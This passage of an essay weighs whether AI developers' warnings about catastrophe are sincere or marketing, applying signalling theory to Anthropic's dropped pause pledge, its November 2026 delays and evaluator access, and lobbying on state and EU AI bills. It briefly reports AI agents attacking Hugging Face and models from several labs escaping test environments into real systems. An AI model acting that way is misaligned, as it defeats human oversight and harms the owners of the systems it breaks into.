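So rivals haven't all copied the message, and the companies that warn are mostly those whose founders were worried before they had anything to sell. This is some evidence that the warnings are sincere, but the pattern also has a commercial explanation. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all needed outsiders' money when they started, and an investor will pay more for a small company that might change the world. Meta and Microsoft had large profits from other products and a lot to lose from frightened regulators. Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers* (2021) describes Zuckerberg inviting Musk to dinner in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, partly because Zuckerberg feared their effect on lawmakers.

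The marketing argument also risks explaining whatever a company says about AI. Transformer's *Does Zuck believe in superintelligence?* raises the possibility that Zuckerberg plays AI down to please investors. Perhaps Meta's investors prefer calm messages and Anthropic's prefer warnings, but anyone who explains both companies' messages this way needs evidence about their investors.

### Fundraising and share listings

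In *Selling You The End Of The World*, written after Anthropic raised the idea of a pause in June 2026, Bode predicted that claims of doomsday would get louder as OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's company prepared to sell shares. This came true for Anthropic, which had filed confidentially for a listing in June. Amodei called for a slower pace in September, and the company's shares began trading in November.

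But Bode's prediction doesn't separate marketing from real alarm very well, because there were also new reasons for alarm: OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and AI was doing much more of the work of improving itself. Amodei also kept warning after the listing, when the new shareholders had already paid. The timing of his earlier essays is mixed evidence. He published his most optimistic one, *Machines of Loving Grace*, in October 2024, a month before Amazon invested another $4 billion in Anthropic. His 20,000-word essay about risks came out in January 2026, shortly before the company closed a $30 billion funding round.

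Coincidences like these are bound to happen. If a company raises money twice a year and spends three months on each round, it is raising money half the time, so a warning on a random date has an even chance of falling in a fundraising period. The chance that two such warnings both do is one in four. A useful test would need a long list of statements chosen without looking at the funding dates.

Rogelberg noted that Altman and Amodei softened their warnings about job losses in May 2026, while both their companies were preparing to go public. The marketing argument doesn't predict this, because warnings that attracted investors would have been useful then. Axios' *AI evangelists chill out on worker-bloodbath rhetoric* (2026) suggests paying attention to when executives make their predictions as well as to what they predict. The executives may have decided that ordinary shareholders and voters,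 unlike venture capitalists, didn't want to hear about mass unemployment. They may also have softened the warnings because the effects on jobs had been milder than they predicted, though Amodei was warning again by June.

### What insiders said, and what it cost them

In 2015, some months before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman wrote publicly that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In a private email to Musk that May, he said that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be better if someone other than Google developed it first. The email, which became public years later in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, is good evidence that Altman's worry was real in 2015, though his beliefs may have changed as the company grew. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that when Altman addressed Congress in 2023, he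 listed risks such as disinformation but left out extinction.

The most widely read warning of 2026 came from a researcher leaving the industry. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic, resigned in September with a post on X that accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which would benefit if his post made AI in general look powerful, but the post also portrayed OpenAI as irresponsible.

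Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10 percent. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and was not clearly on track to have one. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. Senior employees also tend to own more shares, so a cynic could argue that they voice more concern because they gain more financially from the marketing.

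Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people took Hubinger's post, written a few weeks before Anthropic's share offering, for either a terrible gaffe or deliberate fear marketing. In the fuller version that NDTV carried, he said that the risk from present models was low and that he was worried about superintelligence. That part would suit a salesman, since it implies that the product now on sale is safe and its successors will be incredibly powerful.

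The admission that Anthropic has no plan is much harder to explain as marketing. It concerns control of AI rather than AI's abilities, and it contradicts Anthropic's main selling point over its rivals, that customers and regulators can trust it to be careful. It also drew a predictable backlash. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that David Sacks, by then chair of the president's council of science advisers, demanded that Anthropic's public offering wait for an investigation into Coxon's claims. A company planning to sell shares would be unlikely to choose that message for its investors. Hubinger may not have asked the company before posting, in which case his post is evidence of what its researchers believe but not much evidence of its management's motives.

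### Who finds a warning attractive

According to Gioino, engineers, safety researchers, business customers and investors tend to see Anthropic's talk of catastrophe as a sign of diligence, while the general public may learn to associate the company, and AI as a whole, with danger. In 2026 Anthropic ran a television advertisement that opened on a burning house and showed rows of tombstones while a voice asked whether people could trust AI. Anthropic meant to present itself as the company willing to face hard questions, but Altman said he had taken the advertisement for satire.

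AI companies seem to know that fear is a poor way to reach consumers. Serazio studied more than seventy commercials for AI and found that they promised efficiency and entrepreneurial success. This limits his argument, because the messages companies choose when they pay for advertising are very different from their warnings. The warnings mostly appear in essays, interviews and testimony, whose audiences are more likely to be investors, officials, journalists or possible recruits.

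Polls from 2026 showed that Americans disliked AI, even as their use of it rose. NBC News found that 26 percent of voters viewed AI positively and 46 percent negatively. Nearly half of adults under 30 told Gallup that AI does more harm than good, and in a Quinnipiac poll more than three-quarters of Americans said they trusted it only rarely or sometimes. People evidently don't have to trust AI to pay for it, so general unpopularity is less of a commercial problem for AI developers than it would be for an airline.

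The polls don't show that warnings caused the dislike. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet when so many others didn’t?*, reports that opinion on data centres went from evenly split to mostly opposed in February and March, before Mythos Preview was announced or Coxon resigned. By September, 77 percent of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey were worried about electricity prices. Lichtenberg also compares Coxon's post, which passed 100 million views within days, with a very similar one by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024. Leike's post drew 6.1 million views. The anger about data centres probably made people more willing to listen to Coxon. So Amodei can reasonably argue that he didn't cause the backlash, though the warnings may well have added to it.

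An experiment could settle more than a poll if it showed buyers the same model with or without a warning from its developer and measured what they would pay. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on catastrophic warnings measured people's worries, but not their trust in a company or their willingness to buy. The nearest evidence on buying comes from other products. In *Warnings of Adverse Side Effects Can Backfire Over Time* (2013), Yael Steinhart, Ziv Carmon and Yaacov Trope showed smokers an advertisement for an unfamiliar brand of cigarettes, with or without a health warning. The warning reduced purchases when the smokers expected delivery the next day, but increased them when delivery was three months away. The researchers argued that when delivery is further off, people think less about the side effects, while the warning still makes the seller seem trustworthy.

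If AI buyers behave like those smokers, a warning about superintelligence that is some years away should win more trust than a warning about next week's release. That would help Anthropic with a bank that is choosing a supplier, even if Amodei is sincere. A company may also repeat a sincere warning more often because it helps sales, without anyone deciding to deceive. But the same warnings put off many workers, some officials in Washington, and investors like Baker who want the public to like AI.

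Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, so it doesn't need most of those people as customers, but it does need their consent to operate. Data Center Watch counted at least 75 data centre projects, worth roughly $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026. Although the opponents were mostly worried about things like power bills, a company that needs new data centres has little to gain from giving their neighbours another reason to object.

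## When a costly act makes a claim believable

A developer that fears its own technology could publish the same essay as one that only wants to look responsible. Legislators can't tell from the essay which kind of company wrote it unless the second kind would have been less willing to publish it. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, starting with used cars and job applicants.

### Why words alone prove little

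Cheap talk is a statement that costs the speaker the same whether it is true or false. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much such a statement can convey. In their model, one person knows a fact and makes a claim about it to another, who then makes a decision that affects them both. The two want somewhat different decisions, and both know it.

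Suppose the developer knows how dangerous AI is on a scale from 0 to 1, while legislators know only that every value is equally likely. Legislators want the law's strictness to match the danger, so if the danger is 0.3, they want a strictness of 0.3. The developer always wants the law to be 0.1 stricter, perhaps because strict laws keep out competitors. If legislators believed the developer, it would overstate the danger by 0.1. Once they learned to subtract 0.1, it would overstate the danger by 0.2, and precise claims would soon be worthless.

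A vague claim can still be honest. Suppose the developer says only whether the danger is above or below 0.3. Legislators choose the middle of the range, so "below" gets a strictness of 0.15 and "above" gets 0.65. A developer that knows the danger is exactly 0.3 wants a strictness of 0.4, which is equally far from both. If the danger is any higher or lower, the developer does better by telling the truth. But it can't honestly convey anything more detailed than this, and if it wanted strictness to exceed the danger by 0.25 instead of 0.1, legislators would learn nothing from its claims.

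A speaker's words are therefore informative when the speaker and the listener want nearly the same thing. Legislators listening to a frontier developer have a harder problem than the listener in the model, because they don't know the size of the developer's bias or even its direction. A company that fears the cost of a rule will understate the danger, while one that hopes to shut out competitors or impress investors will exaggerate it.

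### How a cost can help

Michael Spence showed in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) that listeners can learn more from a message if sending it takes effort or money. Employers in his model can't see which applicants are productive, but they can see who has a degree. Studying is harder for the less productive applicants. If the extra pay for graduates is neither too small nor too large, only the productive applicants find a degree worth the effort, so employers can use it to identify them even if the course taught them nothing useful.

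A costly signal is an act that would cost an insincere company more than a sincere one, so it can show which kind a company is. Suppose a company gains 5 if people believe it is serious about safety, and an act such as a delay costs a sincere company 3 and an insincere one 8. The sincere company gains 2 overall by acting, while the insincere one would lose 3, so only the sincere company acts and observers can tell them apart. This works only if being believed is worth more than the act costs a sincere company and less than it costs an insincere one.

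If the act costs each company 3, each still comes out 2 ahead, so both do it and an observer learns nothing from it. Both have made a real sacrifice, but the observer can tell them apart only if their costs differ.

The costs might differ for at least two reasons. First, a delay might reduce any company's profits by 8, but a company that cares about safety may value the resulting safer model at 5, so its net cost is only 3. Second, the act might expose problems. Inspectors take up staff time at any company, but at a careless one they also find things that the managers would rather hide.

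The signal can also fail if being believed becomes more valuable. If being believed is worth 9 instead of 5, the insincere company gains 1 by paying 8, so it acts too. Anthropic announced several costly steps in November 2026, soon after its shares began trading and shortly before a new Congress. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) notes that Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, had said AI regulation would be a top priority for the party's new majority. Being believed was probably worth more to Anthropic then than in a quieter year, so observers should discount its sacrifices somewhat.

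### How far one act should move an observer

In practice, a costly act rarely separates sincere companies from insincere ones perfectly, because some sincere companies don't do it and some insincere ones do. Suppose an observer thinks a developer is equally likely to be sincere or insincere, and that 90 percent of sincere companies would do a certain act but only 30 percent of insincere ones would. Out of 100 companies of each kind, 90 sincere and 30 insincere ones would do it. Of those 120, 90 are sincere, so seeing the act should raise the observer's estimate that the developer is sincere from 50 to 75 percent.

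Endorsing an easy bill is much weaker evidence of sincerity. If 95 of 100 sincere companies and 85 of 100 insincere ones would endorse it, then 95 of the 180 endorsers are sincere, so an endorsement raises the probability that a company is sincere from 50 percent to only about 53 percent. A refusal is more informative. Five sincere companies and 15 insincere ones refuse, so a refusal lowers the probability to 25 percent.

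These percentages are invented, and much of the argument about Anthropic is about what they should be. Two people can also reason correctly from the same evidence and still disagree because they started with different estimates. After seeing the first act, a critic who thought there was a 10 percent chance that Anthropic is sincere should move to 25 percent, while someone who started at 50 percent should move to 75 percent.

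A second act of the same strength would raise belief from 75 to 90 percent, but only if the two acts are independent evidence. Acts announced in the same essay usually aren't, because a company that delayed a model for publicity would probably also invite inspectors for publicity. A list of five sacrifices may therefore be only slightly stronger evidence than the most convincing one alone.

### Speaking against one's own interest

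Speakers seem to be more persuasive when they argue against their own interests. Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams tested this in *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966). They gave students a newspaper interview with either a convicted criminal or a prosecutor, who argued that law enforcement should have either more power or less. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for less power, but he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for more, which would be bad for people like him.

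Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken looked at why this happens in *Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change* (1978). Participants read a speech in favour of protecting the environment. Some learned beforehand that the speaker had a background in environmental causes, and others that he had ties to business. In another version, they learned whether he was addressing environmentalists or business people. Participants found the speech more persuasive and the speaker less biased when his background or audience had led them to expect the opposite view. They were more likely to think him insincere when he told an audience what it wanted to hear.

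By this logic, Amodei should be more convincing about danger when he speaks to investors than when he speaks to safety researchers. But the experiments measured whether people believed a speaker, not whether they were right to. The criminal's interview didn't lengthen his sentence, and a developer can ask for a severe law that it expects Congress to ignore. The effect also depends on what listeners think the speaker's interest is. Someone who believes that regulation protects large companies will think Amodei is arguing for his own interest, and won't find him more believable.

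### Four kinds of cost

In 2023, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, applied the theory of signalling to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner. The paper sorts costly signals into four types by when the sender bears the cost. The types come from research on how governments make threats and promises believable. One study in that field, *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, links failures of credibility to outcomes including war.

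| Type | When the sender pays | What a developer might do |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Only if it breaks a public promise | Promise to stop training at a stated level of danger |
| Sunk costs | At the start, with no way to get the money back | Scrap a finished model |
| Instalment costs | Repeatedly, for as long as the commitment lasts | Let inspectors in every month |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but it can recover some of the cost later | Pay for research that makes its models easier to understand |

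Tying its hands costs an honest sender very little, because the sender expects to keep its promise. The other three signals carry some cost even for an honest sender. This suggests that a sincere developer would start with promises, and that observers should ask what would happen if the developer broke them.

One example in the CSET paper was Anthropic, which had a working version of Claude in 2022 but held it back until after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner counted the lost revenue as an instalment cost and praised Anthropic for not adding to the rush to release chatbots. Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, objected to the paper's unflattering comparison of OpenAI with Anthropic a few weeks before the board dismissed him in November 2023.

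That delay may have cost Anthropic more than any other, because ChatGPT became the chatbot that most people had heard of. But it did not commit the company to anything afterwards. Some early investors had understood that Anthropic would not push the frontier forward, though staff later disputed that the company had ever promised this. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it said outperformed its rivals' models. One act of restraint is therefore decent evidence of what a company wanted at the time, but weaker evidence of what it will do two years later.

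CSET's researchers also warned that signals can confuse some of their audience, and that openness can conflict with privacy and security. A developer that published everything about its defences to prove it was careful would help thieves.

### The promise that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's best-known attempt to bind itself was its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. The policy set levels of danger and the safeguards each required. If Anthropic's models advanced faster than it could build those safeguards, it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). The promise did not depend on what Anthropic's rivals did.

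On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version that dropped the promise. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's main argument, which is that if one developer paused and others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the world could end up less safe. According to Futurism, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it didn't make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

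Anthropic also had a less obvious reason for changing its policy, which GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Under the old policy, if Anthropic decided that a model had reached a dangerous level, it could have to adopt expensive safeguards or even pause, so it had an incentive not to decide this. A self-imposed rule of this kind gives a company a reason to avoid discovering bad news. This is a good argument against letting a developer judge its own models, but it doesn't show that nobody should be able to order a pause. If outside testers made the judgement, the developer's reluctance would matter much less.

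Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, thought that specific commitments had been a mistake from the start and preferred public goals. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz points out that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments, and treats the change as a matter of trust because other people had relied on them. In a LessWrong discussion of the new policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalled that Anthropic's employees had described the earlier policy to him as an explicit commitment, unlike vaguer promises, and had told him to hold the company to it. He also noted that Karnofsky himself had written a report recommending commitments of the form "if this happens, we will do that".

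Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, was harsher. In her view, according to AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Anthropic was shedding a "veneer of safety" it had used for marketing. She thinks its policies always paid too little attention to ordinary harms, such as chatbots' mistakes.

The retreat is only moderate evidence of insincerity. In the earlier example of two companies, a company that is careful while its rival is fast earns 2, and an unconditional promise would leave it stuck there. A sincere company might well want to abandon the promise once it saw that nobody was following. If 60 percent of sincere companies and 90 percent of insincere ones would have retreated, an observer who initially put the chance of sincerity at 50 percent should lower it to 40 percent. A more awkward question for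 Anthropic is why it made the promise unconditional in 2023, when it already had several strong competitors. Perhaps it expected governments or rivals to act sooner than they did. In February it said that the industry had not reached the agreement on risks that Anthropic had hoped for.

The episode is much stronger evidence that an AI company's unilateral promises don't bind it. Tied hands are believable when breaking the promise would hurt whoever made it, and breaking this one seems to have hurt Anthropic little. It got some bad press, but nine months later its initial share offering raised more money than any before it. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a board member defended the change as a way to avoid "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to steer towards the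 Sirens once he heard them. Anthropic's policy didn't restrain it in this way, because the company could rewrite it whenever it liked.

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four versions between September 2023 and May 2025, then five between February and July 2026. Such frequent revision makes any single clause less reassuring, though it isn't bad in itself, since the technology changes quickly.

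Anthropic's new policy replaces the promised pause with regular risk reports and outside reviews of them. In CSET's terms, the company swapped tied hands for an instalment cost, which it incurs each time it writes a report. Outsiders can see whether the company is still writing them, whereas they couldn't check a promise about a future emergency in this way.

OpenAI has a similar record. In July 2023 it promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a team working on how to control superintelligence. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported that year that the team had never received that much. Later promises came with conditions. OpenAI's safety framework of April 2025 let the company relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Two months earlier, Google DeepMind had written that its own measures might depend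 on whether others adopted them. Anthropic's promise had been unusual because it was unconditional, and dropping it moved the company closer to its rivals.

### The statement of November 2026

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, organised a signed public attack on the company, *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while the company "races to build it first", and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

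*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) sets out the three charges in the organisers' announcement: that Anthropic presented self-improving AI to investors as a major advantage while warning everyone else about it, that it dropped its promise to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken safety bills. The third charge depends on what the company did about particular bills.

*Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the statement had more than 1,000 signatures by November 24. Most signers gave up very little by signing, so each signature is close to cheap talk too. Some signers also had interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company, Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which depends on open models, and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, became an adviser to xAI in 2023. But no single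 interest explains the list, which includes both Max Tegmark, who wants AI development to slow down, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed it up. A claim is more convincing when people with opposite biases agree on it, so the variety of signers is better evidence than their number.

The charge about the dropped promise is accurate, though the statement's word "quietly" describes the February change poorly, since Anthropic announced it on its own website and Kaplan discussed it with TIME. The charge about self-improving AI is harder for Anthropic to answer, because the company would like a law to limit something it still does.

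Nate Soares, who signed the statement, made a related argument the next day in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), posted under his forum name. He says he doesn't know whether it is right to build a dangerous technology because others would build it less safely, but he thinks anyone who does so must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that force the choice. His example of a missed chance is a television interview in September, when Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he really believed AI could kill all humans. By Soares's account, Amodei turned to Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had just resigned, and then said that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high".

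This is a reasonable test, because a frank answer would have hurt Anthropic somewhat with investors and done it very little other harm. Still, one evasive answer on television is weak evidence about someone who has written tens of thousands of words on the same danger. A lawyer would also advise evasion just before a share offering.

Some former allies now criticize Anthropic too. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". They may think so partly because Anthropic is in the lead, and the leading company is the most likely to build the first truly dangerous model, however careful it is. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic remained true to its vision. A company could say that whether or not it was true, but twelve days later Amodei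 announced several acts that observers can examine.

### What Anthropic gave up

In his November essay, Amodei described the acts as first steps towards following the law he was proposing. The table sorts them by CSET's types, though some fit more than one.

| Act | Type of cost | Size | Can Anthropic reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Instalment | Staff time, and embarrassment if they find problems | Yes, but people would notice |
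| Delay of at least six weeks in training the next model | Sunk, partly reducible | Possibly large for the business, small for the danger | Not the weeks already lost |
| 14-day wait before using new models for capabilities research | Instalment | Small each time, larger if it lasts | Yes, at any time |
| Pause in general releases | Reducible | Lost sales until the filters improve | Yes, by deciding that the filters are good enough |
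| Moving staff to safety work | Instalment | Dozens of people, with more than 100 to follow | Yes |

Giving outside evaluators access comes closest to meeting Spence's condition, because it would hurt a careless company more than a careful one. According to Johnson, Anthropic has given employee-like access to METR, to SecureBio, which studies biological threats, and to Accenture, a consulting firm. Accenture is the least obviously independent of the three, since it announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to bring Claude to large businesses. If its assessors were lenient, a careless company would lose no more than a careful one, and the signal would be worthless. METR sells no such service, so its involvement is stronger evidence.

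The cost of the delay is harder to estimate. Anthropic's revenue ran at about $7.8 billion per six weeks in the third quarter of 2026, but it kept selling its existing models. If the next model would have raised revenue by a fifth (a figure invented for illustration), a six-week delay would cost about $1.6 billion, or more if customers left for a rival in the meantime.

A reader of the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) raised a different doubt. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of building a model, and the reader wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would spend the six weeks on later stages, as it might have done anyway. Anthropic would then have given up almost nothing. Another reader replied that, after such a public announcement, somebody inside the company would expose a fake delay. Shareholders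 can also sue a listed company that misleads them about something important. The risk of a lawsuit makes it unlikely that Anthropic invented the delay, but it doesn't show that the delay was inconvenient.

A third reader pointed to the staff moves as a further sacrifice. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the first moves were indefinite and that several senior leaders were among those yet to move. Anthropic probably gives up more through such moves than it appears to, since a researcher who spends a year on security falls behind in their old field. But it can also recover some of the loss, because its models are valuable and better security makes them harder to steal.

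A sacrifice can be expensive for a company without making anyone much safer. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic's training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Research continues during the delay, and a training run that starts later can use what researchers learned in the meantime.

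The same reasoning casts some doubt on Amodei's description of the delay as "very substantial". If Anthropic's researchers keep improving their methods while they wait, the company may fall less than six weeks behind its rivals. But the forecasters were estimating when dangerous capabilities would arrive, not when customers would get a better product, so their figure doesn't measure the commercial cost.

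The 14-day wait could matter more than the delay, though it sounds much smaller. According to Lifland, if Anthropic kept it up for as long as AI was rapidly improving itself, it would push back the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for a law would push them back by about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months respectively. The forecasters say these medians are very uncertain. They also see some value in practising the technique now, even with a short wait, but would prefer a pause in AI research and an attempt to negotiate a slowdown with China.

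The delay cannot be undone, but it does little to postpone the danger. The wait could postpone it longer, but only if Anthropic sticks to it. The company calls the wait an experiment and applies it to models that advance the frontier. No outside body enforces it, so Anthropic decides which models count and when the experiment ends.

The pause in general releases is weaker evidence than either. Anthropic paused because it found that its misuse filters "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models need. It also delayed its own staff's full use of one model while it tested the model further and improved its monitoring. That summer, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had escaped from test environments, in some cases breaking into real systems. After that, even a company that cared only about profit might hold back a model with poor filters to avoid lawsuits or a government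 order. OpenAI's halt in training after the Hugging Face attack is even weaker evidence of its motives, because the breach forced the company to stop.

By comparison, refusing the Pentagon's terms put far more of Anthropic's revenue at visible risk, but that dispute concerned how customers may use Claude. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) responds to Amodei's claim that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it requires a sacrifice and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances compel its decision in ways outsiders can't easily see. A fair assessment of Amodei's claim would therefore need to include the times Anthropic could have made a sacrifice and chose not to, which the company has no reason to publicise.

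Together, the November acts are moderate evidence that Anthropic's leaders are willing to lose some money and time for safety. They are weaker evidence that the company would accept a law that could block its models, because Anthropic set the terms of each act and kept the right to change them.

Anthropic could make the 14-day wait much more believable without making it longer. It could sign a contract to pay $1 billion to charity each time it used a new model too early, with the embedded evaluators as judges. Only a company that planned to drop the wait when it became inconvenient would expect to pay. Without such a penalty, the wait depends on Anthropic's own policy, as the promise to pause did until February.

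## What developers asked for in public and what they lobbied for

The changes a company requests to a bill are a good test of its support for regulation, because a bill imposes costs on terms the company didn't write, unlike a voluntary decision to delay its own model. The company's motives can still be unclear. A company that wants a law may object to a clause because the clause would achieve little, while one that wants no law may attack the same clause to cause delay. It helps to know whether the company offered a workable substitute and whether it backed the bill after getting what it wanted.

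### OpenAI and the EU AI Act

The European Commission's 2021 proposal put its heaviest duties, such as risk management and human oversight, on "high-risk" uses of AI like screening job applicants. By 2022 European lawmakers were considering whether general-purpose models should count as high-risk too, because customers could use them for such purposes. That September, OpenAI sent officials a paper arguing that they shouldn't. TIME, which obtained the paper and published it in June 2023, reported that OpenAI considered GPT-3 not high-risk in itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways. Under that approach, most of the burden would fall on the business that used the model to screen applicants.

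In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate for licensing. The same month he said in London that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, then took the remark back within days. The final Act, adopted in 2024, gives developers of general-purpose models separate duties, which are stricter for the most capable models, instead of treating every such model as high-risk. OpenAI therefore got the classification it wanted but was still regulated. Google and Microsoft had lobbied for much the same thing, so OpenAI's paper arguing for it may not have made the difference.

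OpenAI's objection was reasonable, since the same model can screen job applicants or write a birthday poem. GPT-3 was also far weaker than the future systems that Altman wanted to license. But OpenAI was resisting duties in Europe, where a law was well advanced, while asking for stricter ones in the United States, where Congress had no comparable bill close to passing. OpenAI may have wanted a better law, or it may have preferred to support laws that were a long way off.

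In 2025 the EU published a voluntary code of practice that developers could follow to show compliance with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, saying the code went beyond the Act. Signing was weak evidence of enthusiasm for regulation because the Act applies to all of these developers anyway, but Meta's refusal shows that a large developer could decline.

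### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, was the first serious American attempt at a binding law for frontier models. Developers of the most expensive models would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, and take care to prevent catastrophes. Early versions would also have created a state agency for frontier models and let the attorney general sue a careless developer before any harm had occurred.

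Anthropic wrote to legislators in July 2024 that it would support the bill if they amended it to drop the agency and sharply limit enforcement before harm occurred. Under its proposal, courts would decide after a catastrophe whether the developer's safety plan had been good enough. The legislature removed the agency in August and narrowed the attorney general's powers. Amodei then wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he wasn't certain. Newsom vetoed the bill.

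Lansing says Anthropic publicly opposed SB 1047, while Amodei says the company fought for it. Each describes part of what happened. In a long post on X in December 2026, which 凤凰网 published in Chinese translation, Amodei says he spent hours a day on the bill for several weeks while running a company of 500 people. He says he drafted alternative structures for it, wrote most of the letter proposing amendments, and tried to persuade other companies to soften their opposition. He thinks this almost worked. He also says an investor made "mafia-style" threats to get Anthropic to oppose the bill outright.

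He explains the amendments by saying that the original bill had no chance. He believed Newsom would almost certainly veto it unless at least one large AI company became neutral or supportive, and he didn't count Anthropic as large at the time. The veto is consistent with this explanation, but it also means that the amendments weakened the bill without saving it.

Limiting enforcement before harm occurred was a serious concession to developers, because a lawsuit afterwards can't recover more than a company owns. Anthropic had a reason besides self-interest to want this limit, since it worried that an early law would require the wrong precautions. Its later letter to the governor counts in its favour, because a company that only wanted to weaken the bill could have kept quiet after the amendments instead of saying that the bill was probably worth having.

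OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, arguing that it could drive engineers out of California and that Congress should handle the risks the bill addressed. Google also objected, and Meta complained that developers of open-weight models could be held responsible for what other people did with altered copies. The drafting problem was real, but Meta's complaint also protected its strategy of giving models away. Musk endorsed the bill, even though it would have covered xAI. More than 100 current and former employees of the leading developers also endorsed it, including some whose companies opposed it.

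### Transparency laws in three states

After the veto, Wiener wrote the milder SB 53. Anthropic endorsed it on September 8, 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. In August, OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the European code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law met a small part of that request by letting California accept some federal incident-reporting rules in place of its own. Meta, which had lobbied for lighter rules, called the law a positive step after Newsom signed it.

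An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but the final law doesn't require them. According to Amodei's post in 凤凰网, Anthropic had prepared a stronger draft that became one of the sources for the bill, and Wiener then had to compromise so that at least one other big developer would be neutral. If so, Lansing is wrong to treat the weakness of SB 53 as a sign of what Anthropic wanted. The draft itself would be much better evidence than Amodei's recollection of it.

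New York's RAISE Act changed more. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Jack Clark of Anthropic said at the time that the bill was too broad and that its fines could hurt smaller companies. Alex Bores, its sponsor in the State Assembly, replied that it covered only the largest developers. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a text much closer to SB 53, with maximum fines of $1 million and $3 million. She signed it in December, and both Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed it.

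In his June 2026 essay, Amodei lists RAISE among the transparency laws that Anthropic helped to pass. This fairly describes the company's support for the final version but omits its criticism of the stricter one. The criticism matches Amodei's stated policy at the time, which was to start with transparency, so it isn't evidence of bad faith. But because Anthropic criticized the stricter version, its support for RAISE can't show that it would accept a binding law.

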